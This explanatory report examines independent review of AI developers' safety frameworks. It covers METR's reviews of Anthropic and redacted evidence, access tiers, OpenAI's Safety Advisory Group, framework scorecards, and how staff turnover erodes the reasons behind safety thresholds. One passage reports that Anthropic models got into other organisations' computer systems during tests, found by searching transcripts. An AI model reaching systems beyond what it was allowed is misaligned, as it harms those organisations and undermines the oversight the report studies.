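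The effect was larger in October 2026, when some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. People who read only the public version would have formed too favourable a view, and could not have known it without the review. A reviewer with access to the full text can warn them, though she may not be able to explain what she saw.

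The public and private versions also differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In the public version, the company wrote that research was significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, though it said a factor above two was plausible. METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

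The public sentence accurately reported the central estimate, but like the invented release procedure, it made a close result look clear.

METR published its own assessment of the speed-up, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the same day as its November review. Over about 11 weeks, its researchers saw internal data and interviewed staff. Most of those who worked on the assessment judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. But METR reported that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

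Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. This is a good reason to hide the methods but a weaker one to hide the size of the effect, since a rival learns little from a number like 1.97. The cuts also serve Anthropic's commercial interest, so an outsider cannot easily tell whether the company made a particular cut for safety or commercial reasons.

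So the public learned most from the review in which METR saw moderately sensitive material, and could check less of the later one, in which METR saw far more. Some of this is unavoidable, because a reviewer with deeper access will base more of her opinion on things she cannot repeat, and readers then have to rely on her reputation.

### Who controls the reviewer's report

*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, although both had publicly endorsed reviewers' independence in September. Three days later, Anthropic seemed to have changed its terms in talks with some evaluators. Anthropic disputed that the description fitted all its discussions. OpenAI said that it removes confidential information but does not seek the right to approve the full text, and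 that reviewers can disclose whether it made major cuts.

On 15 October Anthropic described three tiers of access, which CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* summarises:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can make cuts, which the reviewer can challenge in public |
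| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

METR is in the third tier, as an embedded evaluator with six staff inside the company. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the first tier and needs the company's permission to publish. It is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had just rewritten a threshold on that subject, and SecureBio is the outside reviewer best placed to criticise the change. Anthropic says that it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review. Granting the publication rights before the review would be better, because a reviewer who hopes to move up a tier has a reason to soften its criticism.

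METR depends less than most auditors on money from the companies it reviews. It is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its reviews, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. AI companies do give it access to their models and free use of them, which it also needs for its other research. It could lose these if its reviews were too harsh, although a company that cut off METR after a critical review would attract the attention it wanted to avoid.

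Preparing material for an outside reviewer can also expose a mistake before the reviewer has read anything. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had got into other organisations' computer systems during tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of model activity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of relevant transcripts. Staff discovered this in August while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth incident in the missed transcripts.

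The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no others as serious. The first search's scope was too narrow, and nobody would have discovered this by checking the included transcripts more carefully.

### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

Under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, from May 2026, the company records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. It draws on recommendations, "as available and appropriate", from outside experts and from the Safety Advisory Group, which advises management on releases. Recording the conditions is good practice because it helps staff notice when an approval is out of date.

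The group is not clearly separate from the people who write the framework. OpenAI lists it first among those who may propose changes to the framework, so a member could argue for a new risk threshold and later advise on whether a model has crossed it. The framework has no rule requiring such a member to step aside, or barring members from considering the results of tests they wrote. The group may be careful about this in practice, but outsiders cannot tell from the document.

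Outside advice appears optional, since OpenAI "may" ask for independent evaluations, attempts to break its safeguards, or expert opinions to help the group. In Europe, however, the company has signed the EU Code, which normally requires outside evaluators.

Under the framework, continuing legal and compliance reviews check whether staff follow it (verification), and OpenAI assesses at least every 12 months whether the framework itself is adequate (validation). If OpenAI finds that it has departed from the EU Code's requirements, it must draw up a plan to correct this. It submits important changes to the framework, with reasons, to a board committee and the board of its Irish subsidiary, and publishes the reasons within 30 days.

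But the framework does not specify who carries out the yearly assessment, and it does not bar the people who wrote it from doing so. The company's lawyers decide when additional assessments are needed and oversee updates. They are well placed to notice a change in the law, but not a biology threshold that is too high.

OpenAI's September 2026 proposal on safety cases could let reviewers challenge a particular step of the safety argument before a training run continues, while the company can still change its plan. The same criticism is much harder to act on at release, when the model is finished and the launch date is set. The benefit depends on who reviews the argument. If the team that runs the training writes the safety case and its own managers accept it, the company will have better documents but will still miss the same problems. The Safety Advisory Group could review the case if none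 of its members had helped to write it, and METR's experience suggests that someone should also ask for the evidence behind answers that seem obvious.

### Google DeepMind's reviewers

Google DeepMind also had six outside reviewers assess its safety argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had little contact with the company, which protected them from its assumptions but also left them to define "severe harm" for themselves. Communication was better in METR's 2025 review, because METR could ask Anthropic a question and get a corrected answer within weeks.

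Google also took part, with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, in an exercise in which METR wrote the assessment itself instead of criticising a company's version. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risk from misaligned AI agents that the four companies used internally during one month. Except where the report notes otherwise, METR's conclusions did not depend on important information that the companies had removed.

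This approach lets the reviewer choose the questions and put them to several companies at once. If three developers can answer a question about their monitoring and a fourth can't, the fourth can't easily claim that the question is unanswerable. A company's own report tends to cover the risks the company already has a good argument for. The disadvantage is that METR wrote this assessment itself, so someone else would have to check it, and few organisations have had enough access to these companies to do that.

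### How the written frameworks score

These cases show what a few companies have allowed, mostly by choice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the research group SaferAI, offers a broader comparison. It scores the published frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, it gives a score, supporting quotations, the reasoning and a suggested improvement, so readers who disagree with a score can see how it was reached.

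Anthropic had the highest total score, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have closed much of the gap by adopting commitments that at least one competitor had already made.

Independent oversight was among the weakest areas. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit. Anthropic scored 75% on having a senior executive dedicated to risk, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a related role. The other eight, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, apparently scored 0%. Governance was also where companies could most easily have improved, as the best commitments would have scored 75% and the median was 20%. Specifying who audits whom requires no new scientific research, unlike measuring whether a model has dangerous goals.

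Stelling and colleagues point out that they scored written commitments, which may differ from what companies do. A company with excellent internal auditors could score zero because its framework never mentions them. They also point out that they judged whether a commitment was present, not its quality. A company could therefore earn points for promising an audit even if its auditor changed nothing. A low score on internal audit is good evidence that outsiders cannot hold a company to having one, but weaker evidence that the company has none. Scoring also involves judgment, and the criteria adapt earlier work that Siméon Campos, one of the study's authors, had helped to write.

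Since the study, Anthropic has replaced its framework and given its trust the power to demand an audit. OpenAI has also adopted a new framework, with a yearly assessment and a public record of changes, which addresses a criticism in the study that outsiders could not tell sensible revisions from weakened commitments. If the six companies that signed the White House accord write its promises into their frameworks, their governance scores should rise.

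The researchers also criticised phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which let a company decide later whether a commitment applies. OpenAI's framework still has several of these phrases, including in the passages on outside experts. A developer that wants credit for independent review could replace them with easily checked facts: who reviews the procedure, which parts of it the reviewer helped write, and who receives the findings if managers disagree.

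## When the authors have left or changed roles

Most reviewers want to start by asking the author why a procedure includes each step. At an AI company, the author may have moved to a competitor or another team by then. Staff may still follow the procedure every week without knowing the reasons behind it.

### Departures and reassignments at AI companies

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI around the beginning of October 2026, after three and a half years. He had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Indian Express (*OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*). In an essay for The Atlantic, he criticised the company for sprinting "from one launch to the next" without enough care. Mint reports that he also wanted AI companies to rely more on safety expertise from other fields. OpenAI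 replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

Robinson's criticism was mostly about culture and speed. But he was one of the people best placed to explain the choices in the framework, and OpenAI's reviewers can no longer ask him as a colleague.

OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, has had several heads since late 2023. Aleksander Mądry moved to research on AI reasoning in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had left the role by April 2025 and become an intern on a healthcare team at the company. A later head, Dylan Scandinaro, moved to safety work on AI that improves itself, according to a Hindi-language report by ETV Bharat (2026) on the closure of OpenAI's safety teams. All three initially stayed at OpenAI, so a reviewer could still have reached them.

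Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left in July 2026. His work included tests for dangerous capabilities. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports that the safety teams then moved under an executive who also oversees research. OpenAI's chief research officer wanted safety staff to influence models and launches earlier. Critics replied that a safety team under research leadership has less power to delay a product.

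The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, but OpenAI denies this (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Both agree that separate leaders now handle biological and cyber risks. A spokesperson quoted in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) said that a third area, AI self-improvement, also has its own leaders, and that all of them report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. This gives each area an owner, but OpenAI would still need someone responsible for any rule that applies to all three, such as what to do about a close result.

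Anthropic has lost authors too. NDTV's *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'* (2026) reports that Mrinank Sharma, who led the company's safeguards research team, resigned on 9 February 2026. He had worked on defences against bioterrorism and written what he called one of the first AI safety cases, according to El Observador's *Jefe de Seguridad de importante empresa de IA renunció a su cargo*. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) names Andrea Vallone, who researched policy for OpenAI's models, among those who left the company over a shift in its priorities.

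No public account shows that any of these departures harmed a particular review. The companies may have arranged careful handovers that outsiders never heard about. Some former employees still work on the same problems from outside. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team until October 2024, was later the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*.

### How many procedures lose their authors

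TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports, using figures from the venture capital firm SignalFire, that 80% of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years after joining. The share was 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Fortune (2025) instead describes the group as people hired over the last two years, so it is not quite clear whom the figures cover.

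If the invented developer had 60 safety procedures, each by a different author, and its staff left at OpenAI's rate, about 20 procedures would lose their author within two years. At Anthropic's rate, 12 would. Both figures probably underestimate how many authors would stop working on their procedures, because they leave out people who move to another team.

Having two authors per procedure would help. If they left independently, only about seven of the sixty procedures would lose both within two years at OpenAI's rate. But colleagues often leave together. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left DeepMind for Anthropic in June, and that two other AlphaFold researchers followed shortly afterwards. By August, 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors had left DeepMind.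 The company had also reassigned most of the 29 during the preceding year. AlphaFold is not a safety procedure, but its history shows how quickly a team can break up, even after a famous success.

Rapid hiring adds to the problem. Nolan cites an analysis by the data company Zeki that put annual growth in research and engineering staff at about 152% at Anthropic and about 97% at OpenAI. At those rates, even if nobody left, only 16% of these staff at Anthropic (1 / 2.52²) and 26% at OpenAI (1 / 1.97²) would have been there two years earlier. Most people following an older procedure would therefore have missed the discussions that produced it.

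### What the remaining staff may not know

Suppose the biology test includes an instruction to shuffle the 200 questions before every run. A new tester sees no point in it and deletes it to save time. The author had added it because the model scored several points higher when questions on the same topic came one after another. She told her colleagues why but never wrote it down, and none of them still works on the test.

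The same loss can make a threshold too hard or too easy to change. Some staff will assume there was a good reason for choosing 70% and leave it alone for years. Others will see that nobody defends the number and raise it when a launch is at stake. A reviewer can't tell either group that it is wrong, because nobody knows whether the number came from an experiment or from a quick compromise in a meeting.

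Staff may also be unable to repeat the work. The author may have kept the marking script in a personal folder that the company deleted with her account. If the script used another company's AI model to mark answers, that company may since have withdrawn the model. The team would then be unable to tell whether a rise in score from 132 to 138 came from an improvement in the model being tested or from more lenient marking.

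A finding can also lose its owner. Suppose the head of testing has ten business days to answer a finding and changes jobs on day six. Her successor assumes she dealt with it, and the reviewers assume the successor is working on it. The company keeps using the defective procedure, though no one has accepted the risk.

Former employees are not always free to help. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI staff risked losing equity they had already earned if they did not sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign, and OpenAI dropped the practice after press reports about it. Ordinary confidentiality agreements still exist across the industry. A former employee can still talk to her old company's reviewers if the company, which owns the secrets, gives her permission. The agreements are a bigger obstacle for an outside auditor, who may want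 to hear from her without going through the company.

### The author who has moved to another team

An author who now works on a healthcare product is still easy to reach and can discuss confidential details with colleagues, but she usually has little time. Her new manager gets no benefit from her answers, and she may reply to twelve careful questions with two lines. The head of testing could agree with the new manager to reserve, say, two days of her time for the next review.

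She can also bias the reviewer. She still works for the company, may want to return to the testing team and probably doesn't want to hear that earlier releases relied on a bad threshold. She may also sincerely remember a debate about the 70% threshold as more thorough than it was, and nobody can easily correct her because she is the only person who remembers the history.

Reviewers can reduce the influence of the person who set the 70% threshold by writing down their own view of it before they talk to her. They can then ask what evidence she had at the time, who objected and which other numbers she considered. Asking whether 70% is right would invite her to defend it. They should also look for documents that support her answers and mark any answer that rests on her memory alone. She can correct factual errors in the draft report, but the reviewers should decide what the facts mean.

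A former employee has fewer reasons to protect the procedure, but she may judge it unfairly because she resents the company or now works for a competitor. If she has learned a better method at her new employer, a duty of confidentiality may prevent her from explaining why she changed her mind.

### What happened in software, weapons and nuclear power

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur gave a well-known account of such losses in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). He argued that programmers mainly produce a "theory", meaning an understanding of how a program deals with some part of the world. People who have the theory can explain why each part of the program is as it is and see how to change it when needs change. Naur thought documents could not fully convey the theory.

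In one of his examples, a group wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer. A second group wanted to extend it to cover a slightly larger programming language. They had the annotated code, written discussions of the design and advice from the first group, but they several times proposed patches that ignored what the existing structure could already do. The first group saw the problem at once and suggested simple changes that fitted the structure. Other programmers later worked on the compiler without this advice, and after some years their additions had made the original structure useless.

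Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if people continue to run it. He would rather have a new team solve the problem from scratch than revive the old program from its documents. His essay relies on a few cases, so it can't show how often documents are inadequate. A safety procedure is also much shorter than a compiler, and a few pages might be enough to explain most of the choices in it. But the compiler example is good evidence that an available author can catch mistakes that full documentation does not prevent.

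Later researchers measured some of the effects of turnover in software. In *Organizational Volatility and its Effects on Software Defects* (2010), Audris Mockus found that customers were more likely to report defects in a large project's software after people recently left the organisation. In *Impact of Developer Turnover on Quality in Open-Source Software* (2015), Foucault and colleagues studied five projects and linked lower quality to the work of newcomers. Both results are correlations. People may leave a project because it is already in trouble, and newcomers may get the parts nobody else wants.

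*Quantifying and Mitigating Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss* (Rigby, Zhu, Donadelli and Mockus, 2016) examined files that departing developers left behind in Google's Chrome browser and in a project at Avaya, a telecommunications company. The projects could lose more than three times as much knowledge as expected, so a company that planned for an average year would be unprepared for a bad one. The researchers also tested a way to recommend a successor for each developer. It identified the right person 34% to 48% of the time, and having successors reduced the expected loss by up to 15%, which is a fairly small benefit.

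Some software projects recover after their core developers leave. Avelino and colleagues (2019) studied 1,932 popular open-source projects and found 315 that their core developers had abandoned. New core developers took over 128 of those, or 41%. The new developers could learn from public code that anyone can run, but the reason for a 70% threshold in a safety procedure may never have been written down.

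In the late 1980s, a plant in Tennessee stopped making a secret material code-named Fogbank, which was used in the W76, a US nuclear warhead for submarine missiles. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that when the government later needed more Fogbank to refurbish the warheads, it had few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. Problems with Fogbank cost about $69 million and helped delay the refurbishment by about a year.

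The new team rebuilt the process from the old records, but its product had defects. According to a 2009 article in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Nuclear Weapons Journal*, the original ingredients had contained a substance that left a necessary impurity in the final material, and a modern cleaning step removed that substance. The original workers had not known that the substance mattered, so exit interviews with all of them would not have revealed its importance.

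Something similar could happen with the biology test. It may have worked at first partly because the early models answered almost every question. If later training makes models refuse more often, their scores will fall even if they know more. The author may never have mentioned that the test depends on models answering, because she had never seen a model that refused.

American nuclear power plants are a closer match for the 70% threshold, because many had lost track of the reasons behind particular numbers. Outside engineering firms and reactor suppliers had done much of the design work, and the utilities did not always have the calculations. During the 1980s, NRC inspectors found that some utilities lacked good information on their plants' design bases. These are the functions that equipment must perform and the values that limit its design, such as the lowest acceptable flow from an emergency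 pump. Without that information, an engineer who replaces the pump can't be sure the new one is good enough.

Many utilities therefore set out to rebuild their design documents. The NRC's staff assessed this work in a 1991 report, NUREG-1397. The utilities gathered scattered records, wrote down each system's requirements and the reasons for them, and compared the result with the actual plant. When a calculation was missing, they had to decide whether it was important enough to safety to redo. An AI developer with sixty procedures could make the same choice, reconstructing the reasons for the thresholds that decide releases but not for the format of a test log.

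In 1992 the commission encouraged these programmes but did not require them. In 1996, after serious problems at the Millstone plant in Connecticut, it required all operators to explain how they knew that their plants matched their design bases. The voluntary work had evidently not given the commission enough confidence.

### The case for reviewing without the author

Gaps in a procedure stay visible when its author is absent from the review. If she is present when a new tester asks what to do with an unfinished answer, and she replies, "We always count those as wrong", the reviewer may accept this and forget that the text contains no such rule. A review without her is also closer to the conditions in which staff will use the text.

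When a procedure's author has left or changed roles, reviewers read it without her assumptions. This matters because second checkers tend to add little once they have heard the first checker's answer. It may also be easier to abandon a bad threshold when nobody present chose it.

Some evidence suggests that good procedures protect an organisation from the effects of turnover. *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance* (Ton and Huckman, 2008) followed the stores of an American retail chain for 48 months. Stores with higher turnover generally had lower profit margins and worse customer service, except where managers strictly followed standard procedures. Running a shop involves familiar tasks with quick feedback, unlike judging whether a model could help someone make a weapon. The result therefore supports clear instructions more than it supports leaving authors out of reviews.

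The Fogbank team came to understand part of the process better than the original workers had, because once it knew about the impurity, it could control it deliberately. Perhaps nobody would have investigated if the knowledge had never been lost. The better understanding was a real benefit, but few developers would accept a year's delay to get it.

When the author has left, reviewers can more easily test whether a procedure is clear, because they can't ask her for help. Assessing her judgment becomes much harder, since careful reading won't reveal why she chose 70% over 60% if the text doesn't give the reason. Even when the author is available, reviewers should finish their first reading and trial run before they talk to her.

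### What each remedy costs and can recover

The costs in this table are invented but give a sense of scale. They are based on assumed rates of $1,500 a day for a specialist and $3,000 a day for a former employee.

| Remedy | Rough cost for the biology test | What it can recover | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of the reasons, at the time of the choice | $190 for an hour per choice | Evidence, rejected options, objections | Anything the author took for granted |
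| Named owner and deputy | $3,000 a year for a day each to stay familiar with the test | Someone to answer findings | Reasons that were already lost |
| Validation before handover | $7,500 for five days | Missing steps, unclear wording, some reasons | Problems that appear only with later models |
| Exit interview | $1,500 for half a day each for two people | What the author remembers and will discuss | Facts that nobody thinks to ask about |
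| Paid recall of the author | $9,000 for two days of her time and two days of preparation | Forgotten evidence, the history of a choice | Details that she has forgotten or can't disclose |
| Rerunning the original test | $7,500 plus computing | Whether old results still hold | Why anyone chose the passing score |
| Rewriting the procedure from its purpose | About $400,000 with a laboratory trial | A new reason that staff can defend | Old safeguards whose purpose nobody recognises |

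Recording reasons early is the best value, but it could still be expensive. If each of the sixty procedures contains ten important choices, spending an hour on each would take 75 working days and cost about $112,500. The developer could begin with the choices that determine whether a model gets safeguards. *A Rational Design Process: How and Why to Fake It* (Parnas and Clements, 1986) recommends that software designers also record the options they rejected and why. For the threshold, a useful record would include someone's argument for 60% and the reply she got.

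Parnas and Clements's "A Rational Design Process: How and Why to Fake It" recommends that documents present a design as though it had been reached by an orderly process, because this makes it easier to follow. A safety reviewer also needs to know how the decisions were actually made. If the author chose a figure of 70% because a meeting had run out of time, a neat justification written afterwards would make the figure look much better supported than it was.

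Naming an owner for findings takes little effort and stops them from getting lost. It's best to assign the duty to a post, such as head of testing, and require whoever leaves it to hand over a list of open findings. The successor should sign for each one. But the results from Chrome and Avaya give little reason to expect a successor to recover most of what the author knew.

Validating a procedure before a handover works best for planned moves between teams. The full review sequence takes too long for most departures, but a new tester can carry out the procedure while the author watches in silence and notes each point where she wants to interrupt. Those notes often contain what she forgot to write down. An employee who resigns may give two weeks' notice, which is just enough time for this test, but a dismissal may leave none. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers over the handling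 of sensitive information, according to Mint. A developer that validates important procedures soon after writing them avoids this problem.

In an exit interview, the interviewer could go through the procedure line by line and ask, for each number, what would go wrong if someone changed it. A general question such as "Is there anything we should know?" will mostly produce complaints about the workplace. Someone from the testing team should take part, because a personnel manager may not notice when an answer makes no sense.

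Recalling former staff is harder when they work for rivals. Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind during the 12 months before August 2026, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, according to data Nolan cites. A developer may not want to show a competitor's employee its current test results, and it doesn't need to. It can send her the old version of the procedure, release her in writing from confidentiality on that subject and ask how she chose the 70% figure. Her fee should not depend on her answer. She can supply facts, but the cooling-off rules would still stop her from judging her own work.

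To rerun a test, a developer needs the old model, the exact questions, the marking script and settings such as the length limit. Storing them costs far less than recreating them. But an old model's weights need the same protection as a new one's, because a thief could use either. If the old model is gone, two staff members can at least mark the stored answers again, which would show whether the original marking was sound.

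Rewriting a procedure from its purpose, as Naur preferred for programs, makes the lost reasons less important, but it risks removing protections that look pointless. A new author might leave out the instruction to shuffle the questions, just as the tester who wanted to save time did. Before dropping any unexplained step, staff could run the test with and without it. Similar scores would be some evidence that the step does little, though it might still matter for another model.

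AI models can speed up some of this work by searching years of messages for any mention of the threshold. They are less reliable at explaining why it was set at 70%, because they can easily write a convincing reason that nobody at the company ever had. Staff should accept only reasons they can trace to an original message or document, and leave the entry blank if there are none.

### A 70% threshold that nobody can explain

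Suppose there were no meeting notes about the two biologists' estimate, and the woman who chose the 70% threshold has joined a rival. Nobody on the testing team was there when she chose it. The head of testing is now responsible for the procedure and has to respond to a finding that the threshold has no support.

The validator should begin with the records, because searching version histories and old messages takes only a day or two. The search shows when the threshold first appeared, but not why. Her team then runs the test on the stored models from that period, and the strongest scores 64%.

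The author may have chosen 70% so that no existing model would need safeguards, or she may have picked the number without looking at any scores. The rerun can't show which explanation is right, so the head of testing shouldn't record the worse one as proven.

Next, she has to decide whether to contact the former author for $9,000 or run a new laboratory trial. The trial would need 168 novices, with 42 for each of three models and 42 in a control group that has only a search engine. At $2,000 per person, the novices would cost $336,000, and 40 days of staff time would add $60,000, for a total of $396,000. If the former author knows of evidence that would make the trial unnecessary, contacting them would save $387,000. On cost alone, this is worth doing if the chance that they know of such evidence is more than about 2.3% (9,000 / 396,000).

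The former author agrees to talk. She remembers that two biologists guessed a graduate student would score about 70%, and that nobody tested the guess on novices. The company now knows why she chose the number, and the reason is weak. But the conversation was still useful, because the head of testing can stop looking for a missing experiment and stop suspecting that she chose the number to suit a launch.

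Lowering the threshold to 60% during the trial would replace one unsupported number with another. The developer therefore adds the safeguards to every new model until the results arrive, even though this means wrongly refusing some users.

The trial compares models that score 50%, 60% and 70% on the quiz. Of the 42 novices in each group, 17 succeed at the harmless laboratory task with only a search engine, 19 with the 50% model, 29 with the 60% model and 30 with the 70% model. If the 60% model made no difference, a gap as large as the one between 17 and 29 would appear less than 1% of the time. So a model that scores 60% can give meaningful help, and the old threshold was too high.

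The result at 50% is less clear. The model's users did only about 5 percentage points better than the control group, but the 95% interval runs from about 16 points worse to 26 points better, so the trial can't show that a model that scores 50% is harmless. The developer could set the new threshold at 50% to be cautious, or pay for a larger trial to find out whether even that is too high.

After the trial, the head of testing records the results, the remaining doubt and the names of everyone who argued for a different threshold. She stores the models, questions and marking script with the record. She gives a deputy a day to explain the new threshold to a reviewer without her help, then adds to the record whatever the deputy could not explain.
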